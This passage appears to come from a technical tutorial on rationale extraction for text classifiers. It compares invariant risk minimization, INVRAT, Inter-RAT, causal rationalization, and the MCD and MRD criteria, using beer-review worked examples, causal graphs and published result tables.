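Other objections apply even when the environments are genuine. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse data with invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. If the observed data is a linear mixture of these features and the model is linear, IRM needs more environments than there are environmental features. With too few, some solutions that use environmental features satisfy the constraint and have a lower loss than the invariant solution, so the IRM objective favours them.

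A classifier can look invariant across two environments while still relying on spurious correlations. Suppose that scores for the taste text and the verdict both rise with the smell label. In one environment, the taste score rises by one unit and the verdict score by two. In the other, the taste score rises by two and the verdict score by one. The sum rises by three units in both, so if the scores are equally noisy, a classifier that uses the sum looks perfectly invariant. A third environment in which each score rises by one unit would reveal the problem, because the sum would rise by two units instead of three. Reviews have many more than two properties that vary in this way, such as style, length, vocabulary and every off-aspect topic, but INVRAT had only two environments.

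INVRAT is less prone to this failure than IRM because it selects words rather than a weighted combination of scores. If its extractor selects the taste sentence and the verdict, the environment-aware predictor can use them separately, learn which is more informative in each environment, and get a lower loss than the environment-agnostic predictor. This gap in loss penalizes the extractor. But since the extractor reads the whole review, it could in principle compute the weighted sum and encode it in its choice of words, which would be a form of degeneration.

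Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that, in the linear case, their guarantee requires more environments for larger models. They called this result pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They also warned that splitting a dataset on arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance that the developer is looking for.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one on nearly all of the training data and like an ordinary model everywhere else. Its invariance penalty is tiny. In a test environment far enough from the training environments, it uses the environmental features on almost every example, and its accuracy is close to zero if those features' correlation with the label is reversed. They show that several variants of IRM have the same weakness.

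This proves that such a predictor exists and that the penalty barely discourages it, but not that training tends to find it. The developer of a rationale extractor therefore can't rely only on a small gap between the two predictors' losses on the training reviews, and also needs to check the selected words on reviews that differ from the training data.

### Later tests on text

*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applied INVRAT to about 86,000 tweets labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Classifiers trained on such data tend to flag harmless tweets that mention a minority group or use African American English. Chuang and colleagues tried two sets of environments, one based on lists of identity terms and offensive words and the other on the tweet's dialect. The table shows the percentage of non-toxic tweets that each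 model wrongly flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Non-toxic tweets containing | Ordinary training | Word-list environments | Dialect environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive identity terms | 8.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Offensive identity terms | 81.0 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Other offensive words | 63.4 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| African American English | 16.9 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Environments based on word lists made the dialect bias worse, while those based on dialect reduced all four errors, including the ones that the word lists were meant to address. Overall F1 fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Some of the improvement may come from how Chuang and colleagues chose the final INVRAT models. Among the versions with nearly the best F1, they took the one with the fewest false positives on the development set.

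As a side effect, the extractor in their examples tended to select no words when a tweet was obviously harmless, and the predictor answered "non-toxic". They suggest that the predictive power of harmless words varies between environments, so the extractor learns to leave them out. But an empty rationale can then serve as a code for the label, and it gives the reader no evidence to judge.

Grunenwald and colleagues ran the most systematic recent test of IRM on text. They used a fixed language model with one trainable layer, so the test covers classification, not rationale selection. They created shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions in three ways: the label influences the shortcut, as with the overall verdict; a hidden common cause influences both, as with brand quality; or a biased selection of examples makes them correlate. They varied the shortcut's strength between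 two training environments and reversed its direction in the test data.

IRM beat ordinary training on the reversed test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was always worse, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. These results show that IRM can work on text, but the researchers had designed the environments to expose the shortcut. In the earlier work they reviewed, IRM had no consistent advantage when datasets differed naturally and did better when environments were built around a known bias. The researchers who ran the nine comparisons also found that shortcuts with a meaning of their own, such as actors' names, require a carefully chosen penalty. This is relevant to beer reviews, where a sentence about taste is much closer in meaning to the correct text than a planted comma is.

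Part of the disagreement is about whether lower accuracy is a defect. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the original IRM paper, defends invariance as a goal. He argues that fitting the training data well is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding what is true, and that a model of the true process can have a higher training error than one that uses spurious correlations. In the gueuze review, for example, the smell sentence alone has a higher loss than the smell sentence with the verdict. The argument supports accepting a less accurate model to get a better rationale, but it doesn't help a developer choose the environments.

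A developer can also create environments instead of searching for them. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) does this for reasoning problems, because existing datasets are not grouped by underlying logic. For beer reviews, a developer could make several copies of a review, keeping the smell sentence and smell label the same but varying the sentiment of the taste sentences. The developer would then control exactly which relation varies, but would first have to know which sentences are about taste.

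## Removing shortcuts by causal intervention

INVRAT needs groups of reviews that differ in how well the shortcut works. Two methods from 2023 try to avoid this requirement. Inter-RAT uses a statistical formula to remove the influence of a confounder, and causal rationalization (CR) measures how much a prediction changes when one selected word is removed.

### Observing a feature and setting it

In the brand example, 75.6% of the reviews with a positive taste sentence have a positive smell label, so a reader who sees such a sentence can infer that the smell label is probably positive. But if someone rewrote the taste sentences for good and bad brands alike so that all of them were positive, the smell labels would stay the same, because the taste text has no influence on them.

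In causal inference notation, the first quantity is $P(Y \mid T)$ and the second is $P(Y \mid do(T))$. *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) describes the do-operation as deleting the arrow from the confounder to the feature. Without the arrow from brand quality to the taste text, a positive taste sentence no longer indicates a good brand.

A developer who knows the confounder can calculate the second quantity without rewriting any reviews. The backdoor adjustment formula is

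$$P(Y=y \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_u P(Y=y \mid T=t, U=u)\,P(U=u),$$

where $U$ is the brand. The ordinary conditional probability is the same sum with $P(U=u \mid T=t)$ as the weights, so the two calculations differ only in how much each kind of brand counts.

| Reviews with a positive taste sentence | Good brand | Bad brand |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a positive smell label | 82% | 18% |
| Weight when we observe the sentence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
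| Weight when we set the sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we observe a positive taste sentence, the probability of a positive smell label is $0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.756$, as before. If we instead set the taste sentence to positive, the probability is $0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.5$. Setting it to negative also gives 0.5, so the taste text has no effect on the smell label. The adjustment doesn't change the result for the smell sentence, because a positive smell sentence comes with a positive smell label in 90% of reviews whatever the brand, so the weighted average is also 90%.

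The formula works only for suitable variables. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) gives the two conditions of the backdoor criterion. First, no variable in the sum may be a descendant of the feature, which is anything the feature influences directly or indirectly. Second, the variables together must block every path from the feature to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the feature. Brand quality meets both conditions in this example.

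### The causal graph of Inter-RAT

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, apply the adjustment to rationale extraction. They illustrate the problem with a court case in which two people fight over a trivial matter and one punches the other, who falls, hits his head and dies. The right charge is manslaughter. But intentional homicide is a more common charge, and its case descriptions also mention violence and death. A model can therefore predict intentional homicide from those words and ignore the ones that point to negligence.

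Inter-RAT's causal graph contains the text $X$, the rationale $R$, the label $Y$ and a confounder $C$, called the context prior. $C$ determines which words can appear in the text, and it has arrows to the other three variables. This creates two backdoor paths. One runs from the text through $C$ to the rationale, so the extractor may select words because of a spurious correlation between the text and the rationale. The other runs from the rationale through $C$ to the label, so the predictor may use words that are only associated with the label. Inter-RAT makes one adjustment for each path.

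Inter-RAT's graph differs from the one for beer reviews, in which brand quality connects the taste text to the smell text. It treats the text as a single variable, doesn't represent aspects, and has no specific confounder such as the brand. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the confounder $C$ is hard to observe, and use the set of possible labels in its place because they regard labels as partly observed effects of $C$.

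### The adjustment inside the network

For a smell model, the set of possible labels is "positive" and "negative". Inter-RAT handles the first backdoor path as follows.

1. Before training, it calculates the share $P(c_i)$ of each label in the training data.
2. It represents each label by a vector $c_i$.
3. For each word $x_j$, it compares the word's encoding $f_e(x_j)$ with the label vectors. The similarities $\lambda_i$ add up to one.
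4. It combines the word's encoding with the label vectors, each weighted by its similarity and its share, and turns the result into a selection probability.

Written out, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ as weight matrices, the selection probability is

$$P(m_j \mid do(X)) \approx \text{softmax}\Big(W_1 f_e(x_j) + W_2 \sum_i \lambda_i\, P(c_i)\, c_i\Big).$$

The exact adjustment would calculate one selection probability per label and average them. Inter-RAT averages the scores first and applies the softmax once, which takes less computation but can give a different result. Suppose a word's selection score is 4 under one label and −2 under the other, and the labels are equally common. The two probabilities are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. Applying the softmax to the average score, 1, gives 73%.

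The label shares can outweigh the similarities. For beer appearance, there are about 20 positive reviews for every negative one, so the shares are 20/21 and 1/21. If a word has a similarity of 0.1 to the positive vector and 0.9 to the negative one, the positive vector gets a weight of $0.1 \times 20/21 = 0.095$ and the negative vector $0.9 \times 1/21 = 0.043$. The positive vector therefore gets more than twice the weight of the negative one, even though the word is clearly negative.

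When the labels are balanced, each share is one half, and training can absorb this constant into $W_2$, leaving an ordinary attention layer over two label vectors.

### Off-aspect words that fill the quota

The second adjustment concerns the length penalty, which pulls the share of selected words towards a preset level $\alpha$. Yue and colleagues give the example "He thinks this beer smells great and tastes terrific", where the right rationale for smell is "smells great". If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the extractor has to select four or five of the nine words, and may choose "smells great and tastes terrific". Liu and colleagues (2025) also trace a false correlation to the selection step, but it comes from how the extractor tends to select words and can arise even when $\alpha$ is not too large.

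The remedy is again to have the predictor encode the whole rationale, compare it with the label vectors and add their weighted sum to its prediction score. This doesn't remove "tastes terrific" from the rationale. At best, the predictor gives the phrase less weight, and the extractor then gains less by selecting it.

To test this, they used palate labels to train Inter-once, a variant that adjusts only the extractor. They compared its label predictions with those of the full method on about 30,000 validation reviews. The two performed almost equally at small $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rose towards 1, the full method improved steadily, while Inter-once improved slowly and at times got worse. This fits their account of the quota, but the experiment measured how well the models predicted labels, not which words the models selected.

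### Inter-RAT's results on the original reviews

Yue and colleagues trained on the original, correlated BeerAdvocate reviews because decorrelated reviews contain few spurious correlations to remove. They kept the natural imbalance between positive and negative reviews. All models used recurrent encoders and were tested on the annotated reviews. The table shows rationale F1 as a percentage. DARE is an earlier extractor by several of the same researchers.

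| Target aspect | Sparsity | RNP | INVRAT | DARE | Inter-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 23.6 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| | 20% | 42.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| | 30% | 30.5 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| Smell | 10% | 37.6 | 40.1 | 47.5 | 51.1 |
| | 20% | 43.5 | 37.5 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| | 30% | 36.4 | 33.8 | 44.2 | 49.6 |
| Palate | 10% | 24.0 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| | 20% | 27.8 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 36.4 |
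| | 30% | 22.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.8 |

Inter-RAT has the best F1 in all nine settings, even when the comparison includes the two other models for which the paper reports beer results. On average, it beats INVRAT by 10.5 points for appearance, 14.0 for smell and 1.4 for palate. For palate at 10% and 30% sparsity, its lead over INVRAT is less than one point, which is smaller than INVRAT's variation between runs.

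The comparison with DARE matters more for the causal claim than the comparison with RNP. Averaged over the nine settings, F1 is 32.0% for RNP, 46.8% for DARE and 49.7% for Inter-RAT. Yue and colleagues describe INVRAT, not DARE, as the other method that removes spurious correlations, yet DARE achieves most of Inter-RAT's improvement over RNP on the same correlated reviews. A large gain over RNP is therefore weak evidence that the gain comes from Inter-RAT's causal adjustment.

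Low precision at 30% sparsity is partly unavoidable. The palate test reviews average 126 words, and annotators marked 13.5 of them on average. An extractor that selects 30% of the words, about 38, can't have a precision above roughly 36%. Inter-RAT has a precision of 21.8% and RNP 15.4%.

The researchers also calculated F1 for appearance separately for each label, to check whether knowing the label shares simply helped the model with positive reviews. F1 was somewhat lower for negative reviews but still better than INVRAT's. Replacing the true label shares with one half each lowered F1, including on negative reviews, so they conclude that the true shares are critical for the adjustment. However, the annotated appearance set has only 14 negative reviews, so one or two unusual texts could change the negative scores noticeably.

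### What the label set can stand in for

Liu and colleagues (2023) object that confounders are extremely hard to measure because datasets usually don't contain them. Inter-RAT uses the label set in their place, but the brand example shows that this can remove only a little of the confounding.

Among reviews of good brands, the smell sentence is positive in 90% of cases whether the taste sentence is positive or negative, so the link between the two disappears. Among reviews with a positive smell label, the smell sentence is positive in 97.6% of those with a positive taste sentence and 66.4% of those with a negative one. Holding the label fixed leaves most of the link in place.

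The label also fails the first condition of the backdoor criterion because it is a descendant of the text. In Inter-RAT's own graph, the text influences the rationale, which influences the label. Inter-RAT adds vectors for all possible labels instead of using each review's true label. This avoids the worst consequence, but it also means that Inter-RAT doesn't carry out the adjustment in the formula.

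The label vectors can represent how common each label is and what sort of language goes with it. This may be useful for court cases, where the label set contains many charges and the vector for intentional homicide could represent violent language. In a smell model, praise of the taste and praise of the smell both resemble the positive vector, and the model has no vector for the brand or the taste aspect to help separate them.

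A measure of the brewery's reputation would be a more direct stand-in, but it would have to be accurate. If we adjust for a reputation score that classifies brands correctly 80% of the time, the apparent effect of a positive taste sentence falls only from 75.6% to 71.3%, while the correct value is 50%. The apparent effect falls to 65.6% with a score that is right 90% of the time, and to 52.6% with one that is right 99% of the time.

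Another problem with the first adjustment is that a trained extractor reads only the text, so it gives the same selection probabilities whether the text was set by intervention or merely observed. The arrow from $C$ to the rationale can therefore only describe how the training data shaped the network's weights. The backdoor formula is a causal inference method, but replacing the confounder with label vectors turns it into a change of architecture that works like a regulariser, and experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

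On the court cases, Inter-RAT predicted the charge with an F1 of 85.9%, compared with 80.2% for INVRAT and 79.0% for RNP. NeurJudge, a model designed for legal cases that does not select rationales, reached 87.0%. Yue and colleagues note that NeurJudge uses label vectors in nearly the same way as Inter-RAT but leaves out the label shares. They attribute its lead to its use of the links between charges, law articles and sentences. Still, the comparison suggests that label vectors can improve predictions without the label shares, which are what make the formula an adjustment.

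Inter-RAT also needs a fixed set of labels, which does not exist when the model predicts star ratings as continuous numbers. The researchers suggest looking for other intervention methods in that case.

### When a word is necessary and sufficient

In CR, Zhang and colleagues want a rationale to be non-spurious, meaning that the selected words causally determine the label, and efficient, meaning that none of those words is redundant. They do not try to identify the confounder. Their causal model describes a person who reads a review, marks the important words and then chooses the label from the marked words alone.

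They build on Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation, which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A word is necessary to the extent that the label would have been different without it. It is sufficient to the extent that adding it would have produced the label where the label was absent. CR combines the two in a score for each selected word $j$, the conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency:

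$$\text{CPNS}_j = P\big(Y(m_j=1) = y \ \text{ and } \ Y(m_j=0) \neq y \mid X=x\big).$$

$Y(m_j=1)$ is the label that would result if the word were in the rationale, and $Y(m_j=0)$ is the label if it were not. The rest of the selection stays the same in both cases. The term "conditional" refers to this fixed context.

Nobody can observe both labels for the same review, since the word is either in the rationale or not. Zhang and colleagues therefore need assumptions to calculate the score from ordinary probabilities. Under the first, consistency, the label observed with a given selection is the label that setting this selection would have produced. Under the second, ignorability, no hidden factors affect both the selection and the label once the text is known. They take this to mean that the text contains all the relevant information, which is doubtful for BeerAdvocate because its reviewers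 had smelled the beer before they rated it.

The third assumption, monotonicity, states that removing a correctly selected word never turns a wrong label into the right one. To see why it matters, divide all cases into four groups:

| Group | Label with the word | Label without the word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | $y$ | $y$ | $a$ |
| Word helps | $y$ | not $y$ | $b$ |
| Word hurts | not $y$ | $y$ | $c$ |
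| Never right | not $y$ | not $y$ | $d$ |

CPNS is $b$. The label is $y$ with probability $a+b$ when the word is present and $a+c$ when it is absent, so the difference between these probabilities is $b-c$. Under monotonicity $c$ is zero, and the difference equals CPNS exactly. Without monotonicity, $b$ could be larger than the difference but not smaller. Since a probability can't be negative either,

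$$\text{CPNS}_j \geq \max\big(0,\; P(y \mid m_j=1) - P(y \mid m_j=0)\big),$$

where both probabilities also depend on the text and the other selected words. Because monotonicity may not hold, especially during training, CR maximises this lower bound instead of the score itself.

### One word worked by hand

In an invented example, a review has a positive smell label, and the extractor has selected "lovely", "lemon" and "crisp". Given all three words, the predictor assigns "positive" a probability of 0.90. To score "lovely", CR changes that word's mask value from one to zero, which blanks it out without replacing it, and then runs the predictor on "lemon" and "crisp". If the probability of "positive" falls to 0.62, the lower bound for "lovely" is $0.90 - 0.62 = 0.28$.

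CR then restores "lovely" and scores the other words in the same way. If the probability is 0.86 without "crisp", then "crisp" scores 0.04. If the probability is 0.93 without "lemon", the difference is −0.03, so "lemon" scores zero.

Training minimises the usual prediction loss and length penalty, minus a reward for high scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\,\delta(m) - \mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log(\text{score}_j + 1).$$

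Here $\delta(m)$ is the length penalty, $n$ is the number of words scored, and $\mu$ is the weight of the reward. In the example, the average logarithm is 0.095. With $\mu = 0.1$, as in the main experiments, the reward is about 0.01, compared with a prediction loss of 0.105.

The researchers define the score of a whole rationale as the geometric mean of its words' scores, which is zero if any word scores zero. They add 1 inside the logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but this largely removes the penalty for a zero-scoring word. The constant's value affects how much the sum gains from raising a low score rather than a high one, although the researchers state that it has no influence on the optimisation. With a constant of 1, raising a word's score from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.095 to the sum, and raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.054. With a constant of 0.01, the same changes add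 2.40 and 0.12, so training would concentrate much more on words that contribute nothing.

### Whose label the score explains

The CPNS theorem is a causal result about the person who marked the words and chose the label. CR doesn't have that person's marks. During training, the extractor selects the words and the predictor supplies the probabilities, so the score measures how much a word affects the predictor. Blanking out a word is therefore an intervention on the model. The reward for high scores is a regulariser motivated by the theorem, and it shows what caused the reviewer's rating only if the predictor has learned to judge the text as the reviewer did.

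The two running examples show when this is enough. Suppose an ideal predictor reads whole sentences, all positive, and gives each label a 50% probability when the rationale is empty.

| Example | Rationale | Sentence scored | With it | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | Smell | Smell | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0.40 |
| Brand | Taste | Taste | 75.6% | 50.0% | 0.26 |
| Brand | Smell and taste | Taste | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
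| Gueuze | Smell | Smell | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0.40 |
| Gueuze | Overall verdict | Overall verdict | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0.40 |

CR has an advantage in the brand example. The taste sentence adds nothing once the predictor has the smell sentence, so it scores zero and training favors dropping it. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case with simulated data, in which two features determined the label and a third was a noisy copy of the first. On data like the training data, models that used only the first two features were as accurate as models that used all three, but the average score was highest for the first two features.

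In the gueuze example, the smell sentence and the verdict have the same score, so CR does not favor either one. The reward can also strengthen an existing shortcut. If the predictor has learned to use only taste text, taste words have high scores and smell words have none.

Scoring words one at a time can also underestimate the effect of words with similar meanings. If a rationale contains both "lovely" and "gorgeous", removing either may lower the probability only from 0.95 to 0.93, while removing both may lower it to 0.50. Each word scores 0.02, although together they are responsible for almost the whole prediction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the word scores add up to a valid score for the rationale only under restrictive conditions on how words affect each other.

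Zhang and colleagues score words separately to limit computation. A rationale of nine words has $2^9 - 1 = 511$ alternative selections, but only nine that differ in a single selected word. To save more time, CR scores only a random sample of the selected words, equal in number to 5% of the words in the text. That means four or five extra runs of the predictor for a 90-word beer review and 35 for a 700-word hotel review, where each run also has more text to process. To keep the computation manageable, they removed all beer reviews longer than 120 words, and they name long texts as the main limitation. Scoring whole clauses or sentences, as they suggest for later work, would take less computation and would fit shortcuts between aspects better.

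### CR's results on beer reviews

The beer experiments used BERT for both networks and a public subset of the reviews with one rating per text. Each aspect had 200 test reviews and between about 9,600 and 16,000 training reviews. All methods selected 10% of the words, and none penalized scattered selections. Zhang and colleagues report averages over five random seeds. VIB has the same length penalty as CR but no causal term, so comparing the two shows what that term adds. The table gives rationale F1 in per cent.

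| Target aspect | VIB | A2R | INVRAT | FR | FR, lower learning rate | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 26.8 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 28.0 |
| Smell | 30.1 | 29.8 | 28.3 | 28.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 |
| Palate | 23.6 | 25.4 | 23.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 26.5 |

The causal term adds 8.9 points for smell but only 1.2 for appearance and 2.9 for palate. CR beats every method in the original comparison. However, the researchers later found that they had trained FR with too high a learning rate. With a lower rate, FR beats CR on palate by 5.3 points and is more accurate, at 80.0% compared with 75.7%. CR still leads by 1.7 points for appearance and 3.6 for smell.

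INVRAT was also at a disadvantage because its environments depend on the ratings for the other aspects, which this version of the data lacks. Zhang and colleagues had to use models to predict those ratings from the text, so the environments were probably worse than those in the original INVRAT experiments.

In another comparison, every method included a penalty for selecting scattered words. CR again had the highest F1 for all three aspects, rising to 39.0% for appearance, 49.1% for smell and 38.1% for palate. Adding the penalty raised CR's F1 by 10 to 12 points, more than the causal term had added to VIB without the penalty. On hotel location, CR reached 36.9% and VIB 35.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points for VIB.

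### CR on planted punctuation

For their Beer-Spurious test, Zhang and colleagues planted punctuation at a strength of 80% in the training and validation reviews, but not the test reviews. The table shows each extractor's F1 on the test reviews and the share of planted marks it selected in the validation reviews, both in per cent.

| Method | Smell F1 | Smell marks selected | Palate F1 | Palate marks selected |
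|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 18.4 | 97.4 | 18.6 | 55.7 |
| VIB | 20.1 | 97.6 | 21.6 | 23.2 |
| A2R | 26.8 | 60.7 | 22.0 | 39.7 |
| FR | 27.0 | 41.2 | 21.7 | 11.6 |
| INVRAT | 27.9 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 7.2 |
| CR | 37.8 | 37.9 | 23.8 | 3.0 |

CR selects the fewest marks for both aspects. It selects far fewer than VIB, by about 60 points for smell and 20 for palate. For smell, it is only 2.4 points below INVRAT, less than INVRAT's standard deviation of 3.1, so CR's higher F1 must come mostly from selecting better words elsewhere in the review.

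Smell was harder than palate for every method, which the researchers note but don't explain. This is surprising because, in ordinary training, the methods predicted the label correctly in only 74% to 77% of test reviews for palate, compared with 82% to 87% for smell. A mark that is right 80% of the time should therefore be a stronger shortcut for palate.

The theory also doesn't explain why CR avoids the mark. Suppose the smell text alone gives the right label a probability of 85% and the mark alone gives it 80%. If the two are independent given the label and agree, together they give it 95.8%. Removing the mark lowers this to 85%, so the mark scores 0.11. Removing the text lowers it to 80%, so the text scores 0.16. CR therefore rewards the mark too, though slightly less than the text.

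FR again did much better with other settings. When Zhang and colleagues halved its training time, its F1 was 39.0% for smell and 32.6% for palate, both higher than CR's. Its accuracy for smell fell from 84.5% to 78.0%, compared with 85.0% for CR, while its palate accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many planted marks the retuned versions selected. Given how much FR's results depend on its settings, a fair comparison between CR and a simpler extractor requires tuning both with equal care.

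CR seems less dependent on its own settings. The researchers varied the weight $\mu$ from 0.01 to 10 and the size of the word sample from 1% to 15% of the text. Accuracy and F1 changed little as long as $\mu$ was no higher than 1. They ran this test on the ordinary beer reviews, so it doesn't show whether the same range is safe when the data contains a strong shortcut.

The CPNS score is less useful for comparing finished extractors. It falls as the rationale gets longer, because each word matters less when more words surround it, so Zhang and colleagues advise comparing scores only for rationales of equal length. CR, which is trained to maximise the score, had the highest scores on the ordinary reviews, as expected. FR had the lowest, yet it selected far fewer planted marks than RNP and VIB.

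## Replacing the mutual-information criterion

INVRAT, Inter-RAT and CR all keep the MMI criterion and add something to discourage shortcuts. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue that such additions can only partly solve the problem. They propose replacing MMI with a criterion that builds on one several of them proposed a year earlier in the paper on d-separation.

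### Choosing the weight of a penalty

Methods that penalise shortcuts minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MMI}}(Z) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}}(Z).$$

The brand example shows why $\lambda$ is hard to choose. The extractor can select the smell sentence, the taste sentence or neutral remarks, which count as noise. Suppose the penalty is 1 for the taste sentence and 0 for the other two. The table gives the total loss in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

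| Weight $\lambda$ | Smell | Taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5.56 | 0.69 |

Without a penalty, an extractor that starts on noise can lower its loss by moving to either the smell or the taste sentence, and it may get stuck on taste. With a penalty weight of 0.05, taste still has a lower loss than noise, so the problem remains. At 0.14, taste and noise have the same loss, and only moving to smell lowers it. At 5, moving from taste to noise lowers the loss by 4.86, almost as much as the 5.23 from moving to smell, the true rationale.

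The right weight depends on how much the shortcut reveals about the label. This differs between aspects, and the developer doesn't know it in advance. In practice, the penalty may also fall partly on the smell sentence. In the earlier INVRAT example with environments based on label agreement, a weight above about 7 made uninformative words score better than the smell sentence.

The argument is about the path training takes. In the table, the smell sentence has the lowest loss at every weight, so a perfect optimiser would always find it. Liu and colleagues reason about how strongly the loss pulls the extractor from one selection towards another, but they don't measure this pull or vary the weight in an experiment. CR's results on ordinary beer reviews barely changed when Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0.01 to 1, so at least one penalty is not very sensitive to its weight.

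### D-separation in a beer review

The 2023 criterion comes from a property of causal graphs. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a variable $B$ blocks a path depends on the arrows that meet at it:

- In a chain, $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$, knowing $B$ blocks the path.
- In a fork, $A \leftarrow B \rightarrow C$, knowing $B$ also blocks it.
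- In a collider, $A \rightarrow B \leftarrow C$, the path is blocked from the start, and knowing $B$ or anything that $B$ influences opens it.

In the beer graph, the path from the taste text to the smell label runs

$$\text{taste text} \leftarrow \text{brand} \rightarrow \text{smell text} \rightarrow \text{smell label}.$$

The path from the taste sentence to the label has a fork at the brand and a chain at the smell sentence, so conditioning on either the brand or the smell sentence blocks it. When the smell sentence is positive, for example, the label is positive in 90% of reviews, whether the taste sentence is positive or negative. Conditioning on the taste sentence doesn't make the label independent of the smell sentence, because a direct arrow leads from the smell sentence to the label.

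The smell text is a common cause of the label and the selection of a code such as the dash, so conditioning on it blocks the path between them too. The same condition therefore covers both cross-aspect shortcuts and degeneration, and applying it doesn't require knowing the brand.

Liu and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the rationale d-separates the unselected text from the label, it must contain every direct cause of the label, because a single-arrow path has no intermediate variable that could block it. Conversely, a rationale that contains all the direct causes d-separates the rest of the text from the label if the label doesn't influence any of the text. The entire review also meets the condition, since it leaves nothing unselected, so the length penalty is still needed to remove the taste sentence.

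### Minimum conditional dependence

Minimum conditional dependence (MCD) selects words such that the rest of the review adds as little as possible to what they reveal about the label. If the rest adds nothing, the rationale and the full review lead to the same prediction. MCD therefore minimises the difference between those two predictions:

$$\min_Z\; D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z)\big).$$

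The KL divergence $D_{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the average extra log-loss from predicting with $Q$ when $P$ is correct. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose the smell sentence is positive and the taste sentence is negative. The probability of a positive label is 90% given the full review and 24.4% given the taste sentence alone, so the KL divergence from the full-review distribution to the taste-only distribution is 0.97 nats. If both sentences are positive, the probabilities are 90% and 75.6%, and the divergence is 0.07 nats. The sentences disagree in 18% of reviews, so the average divergence is 0.23 nats, and about three quarters of it comes from those reviews.

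The true probabilities are unknown, so a predictor estimates them. It has its own objective:

$$\min_{\text{predictor}} \big[H_c(Y,\hat{Y}_Z) + H_c(Y,\hat{Y}_X)\big], \qquad \min_{\text{extractor}} \big[D_{KL}(\hat{Y}_X \,\|\, \hat{Y}_Z) + \Omega(m)\big].$$

Here $\hat{Y}_Z$ and $\hat{Y}_X$ are the distributions predicted from the rationale and the full review, $H_c$ is cross-entropy, and $\Omega(m)$ is the usual penalty on rationale length and scattered words.

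1. The extractor selects a rationale from each review.
2. The predictor reads the rationale and the full review separately and learns to predict the label from each. No gradient from this step reaches the extractor, which here learns only from $\Omega(m)$.
3. With the predictor fixed, the extractor selects again and learns to bring the two predictions closer together, while $\Omega(m)$ keeps the rationale short.

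In MCD, the extractor learns from the predictor's output for the full review instead of directly from the true label, as in RNP. After training, the predictor can still predict from the rationale alone, so MCD keeps the certification of exclusion.

### Maximum remaining discrepancy

Maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), the 2024 criterion, examines the text that remains after the rationale has gone. Removing neutral remarks doesn't change the prediction. Neither does removing the taste sentence, because the smell sentence already provides everything the review reveals about the label. Only removing the smell sentence makes a difference, since the predictor then has to fall back on taste. MRD therefore selects the words whose removal changes the prediction most:

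$$\max_Z\; D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid X_{-Z})\big),$$

where $X_{-Z}$ is the review without the rationale. The networks' objectives are

$$\min_{\text{predictor}} \big[H_c(Y,\hat{Y}_X) + H_c(Y,\hat{Y}_{-Z})\big], \qquad \min_{\text{extractor}} \big[-D_{KL}(\hat{Y}_X \,\|\, \hat{Y}_{-Z}) + \Omega(m)\big],$$

with $\hat{Y}_{-Z}$ as the prediction from the remaining text. The training loop is similar to MCD's:

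1. The extractor selects a rationale and removes it from the review.
2. The predictor learns to predict the label from the full review and from the remaining text. The extractor learns only from $\Omega(m)$.
3. With the predictor fixed, the extractor selects again and learns to push the two predictions apart, again with $\Omega(m)$ added.

Liu and colleagues write the two distributions in the opposite order in their theoretical argument, but their training code uses the order given here. The order doesn't affect which selections score zero, but in the brand example it changes the reward for the smell sentence from 0.23 to 0.29 nats.

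MRD has two practical advantages. First, a review with 10% of its words removed still resembles an ordinary review, so predicting the label from it is easier than from isolated fragments. Second, the predictor is trained to find the label in the remaining text, while the extractor is trained to remove the evidence for it. Selecting a dash as a code for the label therefore doesn't help the extractor, because the evidence stays in the text.

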